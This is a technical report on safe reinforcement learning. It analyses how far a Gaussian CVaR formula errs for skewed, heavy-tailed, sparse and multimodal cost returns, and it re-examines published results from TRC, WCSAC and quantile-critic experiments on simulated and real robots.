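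At γ = 0.99 the last factor is 0.0945. A cost of 1 with probability p has skewness (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), which is 9.85 for p = 0.01, so the cost return has a skewness of 9.85 × 0.0945 = 0.93. For p = 0.1, as with the agent in the earlier sections, the cost return's skewness is only 0.25.

For that agent, the normal assumption makes the formula only about 1% too low at α = 0.1. With p = 0.01, the cost return has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.705. The formula then gives 2.24 at α = 0.1, which is 9% below the true CVaR of about 2.46. At α = 0.01 it gives 2.88, which is 17% below the true value of about 3.5. The true values come from the Dickman distribution, which describes the discounted total of rare events at random times.

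If an agent incurs a cost at almost every step, the skewness is negative and the error changes sign. With p = 0.99, the mean is 99 and the formula gives 100.2 at α = 0.1, above the largest possible cost return of 100.

Gerber also bounded the largest gap between the distribution function of the rescaled cost return and that of the normal distribution. *A quantitative discounted central limit theorem using the Fourier metric* (2018) restates this bound as

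constant × ρ/s³ × √(1 − γ)

where ρ is the average absolute cubed deviation of a single cost and s is its standard deviation. The constant is 5.4. For p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 5.4 × 9.85 × 0.1 = 5.3, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Lowering it to 0.01 would require 1 − γ to be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. Even then, a gap of 0.01 would be as large as the entire tail at α = 0.01.

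In one of Tang and colleagues' test problems, a car chooses between a fast and a slow lane over four time steps. The reward at each step is normally distributed, so the total is exactly normal for any fixed sequence of lanes. The problem shows that a smaller α leads to more cautious driving, but it is a poor test of the normal assumption.

### Costs that come in runs

Later theorems allow costs to depend on one another. *Approximations for the Distribution of Perpetuities with Small Discount Rates* (Blanchet and Glynn, 2018) proves a normal limit for discounted sums. It suggests using a normal distribution with the exact mean and variance of the sum, as TRC tries to do with estimates. *A Central Limit Theorem for Present Values of Discounted Cash Flows* covers payments at random times, which could represent occasional collisions. For undiscounted sums along a Markov chain, *The Berry-Esseen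 Theorem for Functionals of Discrete Markov Chains* (Bolthausen, 1980) shows that the error of the normal approximation shrinks like 1/√n with the number of steps n. This rate holds if the costs are bounded, the chain starts close enough to its long-run distribution, and the times between returns to a state have a finite third moment.

These results help only if the dependence fades well within the roughly 100 steps that matter at γ = 0.99. A robot that drives into a hazard zone usually stays there for several steps. In the locomotion tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use, every step above a speed limit has a cost of 1, so a robot that runs too fast can incur costs for long stretches.

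Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of starting a visit to a hazard zone, and each visit lasts ten steps with a cost of 1 per step. Its average cost is about the same as that of the agent with independent costs and p = 0.01, but its cost return now consists of a few large lumps, each about 9.6 after discounting. This raises the skewness from 0.93 to 2.98. At α = 0.1 the formula gives about 4.7, while the true CVaR is about 6.6, an error of −29% compared with −9% for independent costs.

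The standard deviation also grows, from 0.7 to 2.2 times the mean. Kim and Oh's violation counts imply a ratio of roughly 2 to 4. If violations were independent, with the same average rates and episodes of 1,000 steps, the ratio would be only 0.5 to 0.7, so their agents' violations seem to cluster in time, in certain episodes, or both.

A fixed hazard layout is the extreme case of dependence. An agent in a hard layout never moves to an easy one, so conditions about returning to earlier states do not help. A higher discount factor does not help either. The gap between the expected cost returns of an easy and a hard layout grows like 1/(1 − γ), while the standard deviation within a layout grows roughly like 1/√(1 − γ) if costs within the layout are only weakly dependent. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore multiplies the gap by 10 but the standard deviation within each layout by only about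 3.2. The cost return within each layout becomes closer to normal, but the distribution over all episodes separates into distinct groups.

### Skewed costs

The exponential distribution is a simple model of a strongly skewed cost return. Small values are the most common, and the probability of exceeding x falls by the same factor each time x increases by 1. When the distribution has a mean of 1, its standard deviation is also 1 and its skewness is 2.

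Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, derive closed forms for the CVaR of this and many other distributions. For an exponential distribution, CVaR is the value at risk plus the mean. With a mean of 1, the value at risk is ln(1/α), so

CVaR_α = 1 + ln(1/α)

At α = 0.1 the exact CVaR is 3.303, while the Gaussian formula gives 1 + 1.755 = 2.755, which is 17% too low. At α = 0.01 the exact value is 5.605 and the formula gives 3.665, which is 35% too low. The shortfall grows because ln(1/α) increases faster than the Gaussian multiplier as α falls. For α above about 0.34 the formula is too high, because the average then includes many episodes near the middle of the distribution.

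An example from Blanchet and Glynn connects this case with the central limit theorem. When the costs and discount rates are both random and exponentially distributed, the discounted total has a gamma distribution with shape parameter 1/r + 1, where r is the average discount rate per step. Blanchet and Glynn compare the normal approximation with the true distribution for r = 0.1 and r = 0.5. As r grows without limit, only the first cost counts and the total becomes exponential.

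| Average discount rate r | Skewness | Error at α = 0.1 | Error at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | −4% | −9% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | −10% | −21% |
| Very large (exponential total) | 2.00 | −17% | −35% |

For moderately skewed cost returns with a single peak, the error, measured in standard deviations, is roughly proportional to the skewness. It is nearly three times as large at α = 0.01 as at α = 0.1.

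Safety costs can be more skewed than an exponential distribution. The Weibull distribution, which Norton and colleagues also cover, has a shape parameter that controls how quickly the tail falls. A shape of 1 gives the exponential distribution, and smaller values give a longer tail. With a shape of 0.5 and a mean of 2, the standard deviation is 4.47, or 2.2 times the mean. The true CVaR is

2 + 2L + L², with L = ln(1/α)

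which is 11.9 at α = 0.1 and 32.4 at α = 0.01. The Gaussian formula gives 9.8 and 13.9, errors of −17% and −57%.

An experiment in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that this difference can affect training. The experiment compared the Gaussian version of WCSAC with a version that assumes a Weibull distribution. The goal was to keep the outage probability, the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold, below 20% in one test and 10% in the other. The Weibull version met both targets and the Gaussian version met neither. The paper's explanation is that a normal distribution can't capture how fast the tail decays.

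A Weibull distribution, like a normal one, has two parameters, so its mean and variance determine it. A better assumption about shape can therefore help without extra information about the tail. But the comparison covers a single environment and measures outage probability instead of CVaR, so it supports the Weibull assumption only for costs like those in that environment.

### Heavy-tailed costs

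In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme cost falls like a power of its size. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. With a minimum of 1 and shape a, the probability that the cost return exceeds x is x^(−a) for x above 1. A smaller a means a heavier tail. For a above 1, Norton and colleagues give

CVaR_α = (a/(a − 1)) × α^(−1/a)

For a = 3, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 3.23 and the Gaussian formula gives 3.02, an error of −7%. At α = 0.01 the values are 6.96 and 3.81, an error of −45%. At α = 0.001 the true CVaR is 15.0, more than three times the formula's 4.42.

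The formula is more accurate here at α = 0.1 than for the exponential distribution, even though the Pareto tail is heavier. Rare, extreme episodes raise the standard deviation, which raises the formula's CVaR estimate at every α, including values where those episodes contribute little to the true CVaR. When a is below about 2.57, this makes the formula overestimate the CVaR at α = 0.1. With a = 2.1, the mean is 1.91 and the standard deviation is 4.17. The formula then gives 9.2 at α = 0.1, which is 61% above the true CVaR of 5.7. At α = 0.01 it gives 13.0, which is 24% below the true CVaR of 17.1.

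When a is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, because the squares of extreme costs grow at least as fast as their probabilities shrink. The CVaR is still finite if a is above 1; for a = 1.5, it is 13.9 at α = 0.1. The Gaussian formula has no finite value, but any finite data set still produces a finite variance estimate, which hides the problem. This estimate keeps growing with more data. For a = 1.5, the typical sample standard deviation grows like the sixth root of the number of episodes, so it doubles with 64 times as many episodes. For a of 1 or less, the mean and the CVaR at every α are also infinite.

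Raising the discount factor does not make an infinite variance finite. Blanchet and Glynn note that, with heavy-tailed payments, their theorem can lead to stable distributions instead of the normal one. Stable distributions are the possible limits of sums of such variables, and all except the normal have infinite variance.

In most safe-learning tasks, the cost of a single step has a maximum. If that maximum is 1 and γ = 0.99, the cost return can't exceed 100 and all its moments are finite, which rules out a true Pareto distribution. But a bounded distribution can follow a power law over most of its range.

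Capping the Pareto distribution with a = 1.5 at 100 affects 0.1% of episodes and gives a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 5.4.

| Tail mass α | True CVaR | Gaussian formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.9 | 12.3 | +3% |
| 0.01 | 44.6 | 17.2 | −61% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 21.0 | −79% |

The maximum keeps both the variance and the error finite, but the true CVaR at α = 0.001 is still almost five times the formula's value. The formula is nearly exact at α = 0.1, so a user who checked it only there might trust it at smaller values of α.

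### Mostly zero costs

A safe agent often has no cost in most episodes. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) cites this sparsity as a reason why learning the tail is crucial and why safe reinforcement learning often uses critics that predict quantiles.

In the simplest model, an episode has a fixed cost x with probability p and a cost of 0 otherwise. The true CVaR is x × p/α if p is at most α, and x if p is larger. The Gaussian formula gives x × (p + k√(p(1 − p))). With x = 100 and α = 0.1, the values are:

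| Probability p of the cost | True CVaR | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 10 | 18.5 |
| 5% | 50 | 43.2 |
| 10% | 100 | 62.6 |
| 20% | 100 | 90.2 |
| 50% | 100 | 137.7 |
| 75% | 100 | 151.0 |

At α = 0.1, the formula overestimates CVaR when the probability p of a cost is below 3.7%, underestimates it between 3.7% and 24.5%, and overestimates it again above 24.5%. These limits follow from the coefficient of variation, √((1 − p)/p). For p below α, the error changes sign where the coefficient equals the previous section's threshold of 5.13, which gives p = 1/(1 + 5.13²) = 3.7%. For p above α, it changes sign at p = 1/(1 + k²) = 24.5%. The underestimate is greatest at p = α, where the formula gives 63% of the true CVaR, the largest possible shortfall for nonnegative costs.

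The formula overstates CVaR for rare costs because the standard deviation shrinks roughly like √p, while the true CVaR shrinks like p. If the agent becomes 100 times less likely to fail, the true CVaR falls by a factor of 100, but the formula's value falls by a factor of only about 10. For common costs, the formula's value can exceed x, the largest possible cost, because it always adds k standard deviations to the mean.

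A smaller α widens the range in which the formula is too low, measured as a ratio between the two ends.

| Tail mass α | Formula too low for p between |
|---|---|
| 0.125 | 5.2% and 26.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% and 24.5% |
| 0.05 | 1.2% and 19.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.07% and 12.3% |

The effect on a trained agent depends on how strict the limit is. Suppose a failure costs 100 and α = 0.1. With a limit of 65, the true CVaR allows a failure probability of up to 6.5%, but the formula allows up to 10.7%. With a limit of 10, the true CVaR allows up to 1%, but the formula allows only 0.3%. The agent can fail too often under a loose limit, while a strict limit makes it avoid failures more than the user asked, probably reducing its reward.

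Real failures vary in cost. Suppose 10% of episodes have a cost, exponentially distributed with a mean of 100. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 is still 100, because the worst tenth is exactly the episodes with a cost. But the standard deviation rises from 30 to 43.6, so the Gaussian formula gives 86.5 instead of 62.6. The extra variation happens to cancel much of the error. The lower failure probability at which the error changes sign also rises, from p = 3.7% to 7.3%.

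At α = 0.01, variation in the size of failures makes the formula much less accurate. The worst hundredth of episodes are the worst tenth of failures, and their average cost is 100 × (1 + ln 10) = 330. The formula gives 126, an error of −62%. If every failure had a fixed cost of 100, the error would be −10%.

In Kim and Oh's tasks, the cost used for training is never exactly zero. It is a sigmoid, a smooth step function, of the distance to the nearest hazard, and equals one half at the hazard's edge, close to 0 far away and, if the step is steep, close to 1 deep inside. An agent that stays clear of hazards therefore still collects a small background cost. If this background is the same in every episode, it raises the mean, the formula's value and the true CVaR by the same amount, so the absolute error is unchanged but the percentage error shrinks because the true CVaR is larger. The percentage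 error can then be low even when there is a large error in the part of the cost that reflects contact with hazards.

### Several modes

A distribution with several peaks, or modes, arises when episodes fall into distinct groups, such as successes and failures. The simplest example is a cost return that is either zero or a fixed amount. If the cost return is 0 with probability 0.575 and 600 with probability 0.425, the mean is 255 and the standard deviation is 296.6. At α = 0.1 the Gaussian formula gives 255 + 1.755 × 296.6 = 775.5, although no episode costs more than 600.

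In practice, cost returns also vary within each group. Suppose they average 150 in ordinary episodes and 750 in failed ones, and are normal within each group with a standard deviation of 50. If a share w > 0.1 of episodes fails, the worst tenth of episodes are all failures. The true CVaR is then 750 + 50 × k(0.1/w), because it averages only the worst fraction 0.1/w of the failures. If less than a tenth fail, the worst tenth contains all the failures and the ordinary episodes with the highest cost returns.

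| Share of failed episodes | True CVaR at α = 0.1 | Gaussian formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 238 | 238 | 0% |
| 0.5% | 264 | 268 | +1% |
| 5% | 501 | 426 | −15% |
| 10% | 750 | 538 | −28% |
| 20% | 790 | 700 | −11% |
| 30% | 805 | 820 | +2% |
| 50% | 820 | 984 | +20% |
| 75% | 831 | 1,064 | +28% |
| 100% | 838 | 838 | 0% |

The formula is exact at both ends of the table, where only one normal group remains. In between, it underestimates the true value when the share of failures is from about 1% to 28%, and overestimates it otherwise. The underestimate is largest when the share is close to α. At a share of 10%, the error is −28%. It would be −30% if neither group varied internally, so nearly all of it comes from pooling the groups, as with the easy and hard layouts.

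During training, a policy may move through the whole table from bottom to top. The formula overestimates the agent's risk at first, when most episodes fail. Its value then falls too fast as the agent improves, and it underestimates the risk at failure rates between 28% and 1%. At α = 0.1, lowering the failure rate from 50% to 10% cuts the true CVaR by only 9% but the formula's value by 45%. The policy can then satisfy the constraint, and so have no further pressure to improve, while every episode in the worst tenth is still a failure.

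A task's design can create such groups, as the collision cost does in Kim and Oh's Jackal robot task. That cost equals the number of steps left, so earlier collisions add much more to the cost return. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 adds 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 900 = 329, while one at step 500 adds only 3.3. Early collisions can therefore form a long upper tail, while late ones are hard to distinguish from ordinary episodes, so the cost return may be both multimodal and strongly skewed.

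### Sign and size of the error

The table lists the main cases. "Fixed cost" means a cost that takes a single nonzero value with the stated probability and is 0 otherwise, and "two groups" means the ordinary and failed episodes in the last example.

| Cost return | Error at α = 0.1 | Error at α = 0.01 | Effect of lowering α further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 0/1 costs, probability 0.1 per step | −1% | −3% | Shortfall grows slowly |
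| Independent 0/1 costs, probability 0.01 per step | −9% | −17% | Shortfall grows slowly |
| Rare ten-step visits to a hazard | −29% | −42% | Shortfall grows slowly |
| Exponential | −17% | −35% | Shortfall slowly approaches 100% |
| Weibull, shape 0.5 | −17% | −57% | Shortfall approaches 100% |
| Pareto, shape 3 | −7% | −45% | Shortfall quickly approaches 100% |
| Pareto, shape 2.1 | +61% | −24% | Shortfall quickly approaches 100% |
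| Pareto, shape 1.5, capped at 100 | +3% | −61% | Shortfall peaks at α = 0.001 |
| Fixed cost, probability 1% | +85% | −72% | Shortfall shrinks slowly |
| Fixed cost, probability 10% | −37% | −10% | Formula too high below α = 0.0035 |
| Fixed cost, probability 42.5% | +29% | +74% | Overstatement grows |
| Two groups, 10% failures | −28% | −15% | Formula too high below about α = 0.0003 |
| Two groups, 50% failures | +20% | +45% | Overstatement grows |

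## What trained agents show

The errors so far were calculated for assumed cost distributions. Experiments with trained agents can show which of these distributions occur in practice, and whether training with the Gaussian formula leads to worse tails than training without it.

### TRC on simulated robots

Kim and Oh trained TRC on the goal task of Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. In this task, a robot must reach a target without crossing hazard zones, and a new target appears each time it succeeds. They used a simple point robot, a car and a four-legged robot called doggo. Because doggo is hard to train directly, they first trained a low-level controller to walk to a given spot, and the safe-learning agent only chose the spots. They used α = 0.125 and d = 0.025 for TRC, and ran every method with five random seeds.

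Two of the baselines, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, limit the mean cost. TRPO-Lagrangian combines trust-region steps with a Lagrange multiplier. Kim and Oh ran both with limits of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025 and reported the best result. The other three baselines, WCSAC, PG-CVaR and CPPO, limit CVaR and used the same limit as TRC.

A violation is an entry into a hazard zone. The score is an episode's total reward divided by one plus its number of violations. The violation rate in the table is the number of violations divided by the episode length. The last column is this report's own calculation, explained below.

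| Task | Method | Score | Mean violation rate | Reported CVaR | Largest possible CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | TRC | 12.9 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Point | CPO | 8.3 | 0.020 | 0.058 | 0.081 |
| Point | WCSAC | −0.2 | 0.016 | 0.167 | 0.128 |
| Car | TRC | 15.6 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Car | CPO | 12.9 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.059 |
| Car | WCSAC | 5.6 | 0.003 | 0.067 | 0.024 |
| Doggo | TRC | 11.1 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
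| Doggo | CPO | 6.0 | 0.021 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Doggo | WCSAC | 10.5 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

TRC had the best score on all three robots. Kim and Oh report that it scored 1.93 times as high as the second-best method on average, but this average includes a ratio of 3.91 from the test on a real robot. The average for the three simulated tasks alone is 1.27.

The score also gives little information about the tail. An episode with a reward of 25 scores 25 without a violation, 12.5 with one and 0.25 with 99. The first violation halves the score, but a disastrous episode scores only slightly lower than a bad one.

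TRC and CPO take the same kind of trust-region step, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the tail term. But TRC's mean violation rates of 0.002 to 0.004 are below the strictest limit set for CPO. CPO might have done as well with a limit of 0.003, but Kim and Oh do not report such a run. TRC and WCSAC use the same Gaussian formula with different optimisers, so the gap between their results can't be used to test whether costs are normally distributed.

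### Reading the reported tails again

All of TRC's reported CVaRs are below 0.025, so Kim and Oh conclude that it satisfied its constraint in every task. However, they calculated these values with the Gaussian formula instead of averaging the worst episodes, so the evaluation assumes the Gaussian approximation it would need to test. The evaluation also uses the violation rate, whereas TRC limits the discounted sum of the smooth training cost.

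The published figures still allow a partial check. Kim and Oh do not restate α for the evaluation, so the following calculations assume that it is again 0.125, which makes k = 1.647. On the point task, TRC's standard deviation is then

(0.017 − 0.003)/1.647 = 0.0085

The standard deviation is almost three times the mean. A normal distribution with these values would give 36% of episodes a negative number of violations. The published figures have only three decimals, so the exact share could be anywhere from 33% to 39%. The corresponding share is about 41% for the car and 33% for doggo. The violation rates of trained TRC agents are therefore far from normal. Their discounted cost returns may be somewhat closer to normal, since the smooth cost adds a small amount in every episode.

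Most of Kim and Oh's conclusion still holds without the Gaussian assumption. The true CVaR can't exceed either the mean divided by α or the mean plus 2.646 standard deviations. The last column of the table gives the smaller of these two bounds. Allowing for rounding, TRC's true CVaR was at most 0.026 on the point task, 0.020 on the car task and 0.029 on the doggo task. The car agent therefore met the limit whatever the shape of its distribution, and the other two could have exceeded it by at most 16%.

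WCSAC's reported CVaR of 0.167 on the point task is impossible for a quantity that is never negative and has a mean of 0.016. The CVaR can be at most 0.128, or 0.132 if the mean was rounded down. In one distribution that matches WCSAC's mean and variance, 3% of episodes have violations on 54% of their steps and the rest have none. Robots that get stuck in a hazard zone would produce this pattern, and Yang and colleagues describe an agent that could get stuck this way early in training.

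The inflated values can also change the ranking of methods. On the point task, WCSAC's reported CVaR was slightly worse than PG-CVaR's, at 0.167 against 0.158. But WCSAC's true CVaR was at most 0.132, while PG-CVaR's mean cost was 0.026, so its true CVaR could have been as high as 0.208.

Kim and Oh attribute WCSAC's low scores to multipliers that rise quickly after early violations and make the agent too cautious. That explanation doesn't fit the point task, where WCSAC's mean violation rate is five times TRC's.

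Some of the evidence for TRC does not depend on the Gaussian formula. On the point task, Kim and Oh plot the total number of violations during training against the final reward, and TRC has few violations and a high reward. They also report that the off-policy version, which keeps the Gaussian formula, had the fewest total violations of the methods they compared. These are direct counts, but a total over all episodes does not show how bad the worst episodes were.

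### Ten episodes on a real robot

Kim and Oh also trained agents to steer a wheeled Jackal robot in simulation, then ran them on the real robot without further training. Each method completed ten episodes. TRC never hit an obstacle and collected a reward of 12.5. CPO hit an obstacle in four episodes and collected 3.2. WCSAC had no collisions either, but its reward of −0.6 suggests it barely attempted the task.

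Ten episodes give little information about a tail. A robot that collides in 12.5% of episodes has a 26% chance of completing ten without a collision. With 95% confidence, TRC's result rules out only collision rates above about 26%.

For TRC, Kim and Oh report a mean violation rate of 0.004 and a CVaR of 0.024, just under the limit. If they computed this CVaR from the ten episodes with the same formula and α, the standard deviation was (0.024 − 0.004)/1.647 = 0.0121, about three times the mean. Apart from rounding and the choice between dividing by nine or ten in the variance, that is the largest ratio ten nonnegative numbers can have, and they reach it only when nine of them are zero. So almost all of TRC's violations must have occurred in a single episode, with a violation rate of about 0.04.

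The worst eighth of ten episodes consists of the worst episode and a quarter of the second worst. The average over this eighth is about 0.04/1.25 = 0.032, and at least 0.030 under any rounding that fits the published figures. TRC's CVaR was therefore slightly above the limit of 0.025 when computed directly, but slightly within it under the Gaussian formula. Neither result is reliable, because each depends on one episode.

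### Tails measured from sorted episodes

Tetteh and Fleming avoid the circularity by averaging the ten worst of 100 episodes. They find that the average cost of the worst tenth can be almost ten times the overall mean, close to the maximum possible at α = 0.1. Dividing this ratio by ten gives the share of total cost that falls in the worst tenth of episodes. The table shows this share, calculated for this report, for two methods. SAC-Lagrangian penalises the mean cost. OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, uses critics that predict quantiles of the cost return.

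| Task | Method | Mean episode cost | Average of worst tenth | Share of all cost in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPush1 | OQ-SAC | 20 | 204 | About 100% |
| PointPush1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 8 | 76 | 95% |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 55 | 475 | 86% |
| CarButton1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 49 | 331 | 68% |
| PointButton1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 45 | 245 | 54% |
| HalfCheetah | SAC-Lagrangian | 308 | 597 | 19% |

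Tetteh and Fleming report a ratio of 10.2 for OQ-SAC on PointPush1, which is above the maximum of 10. They probably divided by a rounded mean, since a mean of 20.4 would give exactly 10.

In the first five rows, which are navigation tasks, a few episodes account for most of the cost. This is the mostly-zero shape, for which the Gaussian formula can err in either direction. Tetteh and Fleming do not report standard deviations, so the size of the error is unknown. For SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1, the standard deviation must be at least (76 − 8)/3 = 22.7, so the formula would give at least 48, compared with the true value of 76. But if the costly episodes were much rarer than one in ten, the standard deviation would be larger and the formula could give more than 76.

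Tetteh and Fleming separately tested OQ-SAC in a single training run on PointGoal1 with only two hazards, and reported enough detail for a rough estimate. Of 100 episodes, 94 stayed within the budget of 25, but the worst ten averaged 116. Even if the four best of those ten each cost the full 25, the six unsafe episodes averaged at least 177. If the six cost the same and the other 94 cost nothing, each of the six cost 194, and the Gaussian formula would put the average of the worst ten at 92, about a fifth too low.

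HalfCheetah, a running robot with a speed limit, shows the opposite problem. Tetteh and Fleming ran one SAC-Lagrangian policy for 200 episodes and found that the costs formed two separate clusters, with 85 episodes above 250, a failure share of 42.5%. If costs vary little within each cluster and are close to zero in the lower one, the formula overstates CVaR at α = 0.1 by almost 30%. On PointButton1, the costs were more spread out, and only six of 200 episodes exceeded 250.

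These shapes come from agents trained by methods other than TRC, mostly with limits on the mean. Training an agent to keep μ + kσ low also discourages variance, so its distribution may have a different shape.

### Gaussian and quantile critics in a toy game

Yang and colleagues (2022) compared the Gaussian and quantile versions of WCSAC, which use the same policy update and multiplier adjustment rule and differ only in the critic for the cost return. This comparison is the most direct test of the Gaussian formula, although it uses a Lagrangian method instead of a trust region.

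Yang and colleagues' first environment is the spy game, in which the agent chooses a risk level a between 0 and 1 for each mission. The cost of a mission is uniform between 0.5a and 1.5a, and higher risk also brings a higher reward on average. In one variant, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is close to normally distributed. In the other, a spy must retire after five missions if the average reward is 0.15 or less, which splits the total costs into a low and a high group. Yang and colleagues trained agents on both variants at several values of α and ran each final policy for 10,000 episodes.

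In the first variant, CVaR stayed below the limit of 25 with both critics, though the Gaussian version was more cautious than necessary at small α. In the second, with a limit of 15, the quantile version was safe at every α, while the Gaussian version was safe only for α between 0.7 and 1 and became increasingly unsafe as α fell. Yang and colleagues interpret this as the tail underestimation they warn about.

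The rules of the game suggest a different explanation. Even a spy who takes no risk has only a 22.5% chance of having to retire early, assuming a single check after mission five. More than three quarters of all spies are therefore in the high-cost group, and for such a distribution the Gaussian formula overestimates CVaR at α = 0.1. For example, if the agent always chooses a = 0.15, about 2.4% of spies retire early, and the total cost has a mean of 14.7 and a standard deviation of 2.2. The formula then gives a CVaR of 18.6, while the true value is about 15.8. With accurate moments, the Gaussian agent should have been too cautious.

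The more likely cause is how the critic learned the mean and variance. The square-root loss, which Yang and colleagues use with one-step targets, is one possible cause because it tends to push the estimated variance down. An underestimated variance would matter most at small α, where k is large, which matches the second variant's results. It does not explain why the Gaussian version was too cautious in the first variant, where the formula is almost exact. The Gaussian critic failed in this game, but the experiment does not show that the normal assumption caused the failure.

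### The same critics in Safety Gym

Yang and colleagues then trained both versions on three robot tasks with ten random seeds each. StaticEnv has one fixed hazard and a cost limit of 8. PointGoal and CarButton have more obstacles and a cost limit of 25. They evaluated each method on 1,000 episodes and measured CVaR at α = 0.5, the average cost over the worse half of episodes.

| Task and limit | Critic and training α | Return | Mean episode cost | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
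|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv, 8 | Gaussian, 1.0 | 0.75 | 8.0 | 13.4 |
| StaticEnv, 8 | Quantile, 1.0 | 0.46 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| StaticEnv, 8 | Gaussian, 0.5 | 0.66 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| StaticEnv, 8 | Quantile, 0.5 | 0.40 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| PointGoal, 25 | Gaussian, 1.0 | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 |
| PointGoal, 25 | Quantile, 1.0 | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 |
| PointGoal, 25 | Gaussian, 0.5 | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| PointGoal, 25 | Quantile, 0.5 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 |
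| CarButton, 25 | Gaussian, 1.0 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| CarButton, 25 | Quantile, 1.0 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| CarButton, 25 | Gaussian, 0.5 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| CarButton, 25 | Quantile, 0.5 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

The table is weaker evidence against the Gaussian formula than it first appears. With α = 0.5, the quantile version met the limit in all three tasks, while the Gaussian version met it only in StaticEnv. But the Gaussian version also failed in PointGoal and CarButton with α = 1, where the formula is just the mean. Those agents had mean costs of 40.4 and 65.0 against a limit of 25, so the shape of the tail did not cause those failures.

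The excess is also too large to come mainly from the Gaussian approximation. For nonnegative costs at α = 0.5, the true CVaR can be at most 11% above the Gaussian formula's value, but the agents trained at this α exceeded the limit by 53% in PointGoal and 152% in CarButton.

In Yang and colleagues' plots for the two harder tasks, the multipliers of the Gaussian versions soon settled at small values, as if the policies were already safe. They infer that the estimated cost had converged below the limit while the real cost was still above it. They suspect that quantile regression improves exploration and helps prevent overfitting. If so, its advantage comes from learning a better critic in general, including a better mean.

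Discounting may also contribute. Yang and colleagues convert the limit on episode cost into a limit on the cost return by assuming that costs are spread evenly over the episode, which they concede is not strictly correct. For an episode cost limit of 25, episodes of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the cost-return limit is 25 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰)/(0.01 × 1,000) = 2.5. Both critics use the same conversion, so it does not explain the difference between them, but it can move either agent's episode cost away from 25.

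The published tail values also imply surprisingly little variation in cost between episodes. For the Gaussian agent trained on PointGoal with α = 0.5, the worse half of episodes averages 38.3 and the mean is 37.2, so the better half must average 36.1. If violations occurred independently at the mean rate in 1,000-step episodes, the worse half would average about 42, and clustered violations would raise that average further. Either the agent's costs were unusually regular or the tail values do not reflect all the variation between episodes.

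The quantile agents were safer but had lower returns. In PointGoal, the quantile agent's return at α = 0.5 was 9.2, compared with 19.5 for the Gaussian agent, and in CarButton the quantile agent got almost no return. The comparison therefore does not show which critic gives the higher return at equal risk.

### A task where the Gaussian critic did better

Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) obtained the opposite result in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, D-ATACOM, learns a safety constraint from data and uses a known model of the robot's motion to convert the policy's actions into ones that satisfy the constraint. The constraint is a CVaR limit on the discounted sum of future violations. The critic is usually Gaussian, but they also tried a quantile network.

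In the test task, a wheeled robot must reach a target while another robot moves around the room and swings its arm. The first robot observes the position of the other's hand but not its joints, so the danger is partly unpredictable. When both critics used the same settings, the Gaussian one was slightly better in both performance and safety.

Günster and colleagues tuned the settings for the Gaussian critic and suspect that this favored it. They add that the Gaussian critic predicted more uncertainty, which helped in this environment, and that the quantile version would need a smaller cost budget or a lower accepted risk to match it. If they are right, the Gaussian critic did better because it provided a larger safety margin, not because it described the costs more accurately.

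The experiment is also insensitive to the shape of the tail. The tuned accepted-risk setting for this task is 0.5, so the constraint averages the worse half of outcomes, as in the robot tasks of Yang and colleagues. D-ATACOM also adjusts its threshold according to the costs it observes. If a critic's risk estimates are consistently too high or too low, the threshold can shift to compensate. Günster and colleagues found that this adjustment reduced the effect of the accepted-risk setting, and it could hide an error in the formula in the same way.

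Their printed CVaR formula also has a misprint. It multiplies the Gaussian factor by the variance instead of the standard deviation. If the code did the same, the critic would overstate the tail term when the standard deviation is above 1 and understate it when it is below 1, and its "higher uncertainty" would be partly an artefact.

The two comparisons conflict less than their headline results suggest. In the robot tasks of Yang and colleagues, a step costs 1 if an unsafe interaction happens and 0 otherwise. In the task of Günster and colleagues, the cost measures how far the robot intrudes into a safety margin, so it changes gradually and is easier to learn. Günster and colleagues still want to examine the quantile version with sparse cost feedback.

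### Fixed penalties on running robots

Tetteh and Fleming also trained a Gaussian version of WCSAC on four running robots with speed limits. They used α = 0.1, where the shape of the tail matters more than at 0.5. They counted a method as safe only if the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of at most 25 in every training run.

| Robot | Gaussian WCSAC: return | Gaussian WCSAC: average of worst tenth | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: average of worst tenth |
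|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,756 | 0 | 2,868 | 0 |
| Ant | −683 | 4.5 | 2,656 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 481 | 34.3 | 1,617 | 10.7 |
| Hopper | 1,016 | 179.8 | 877 | 1.0 |

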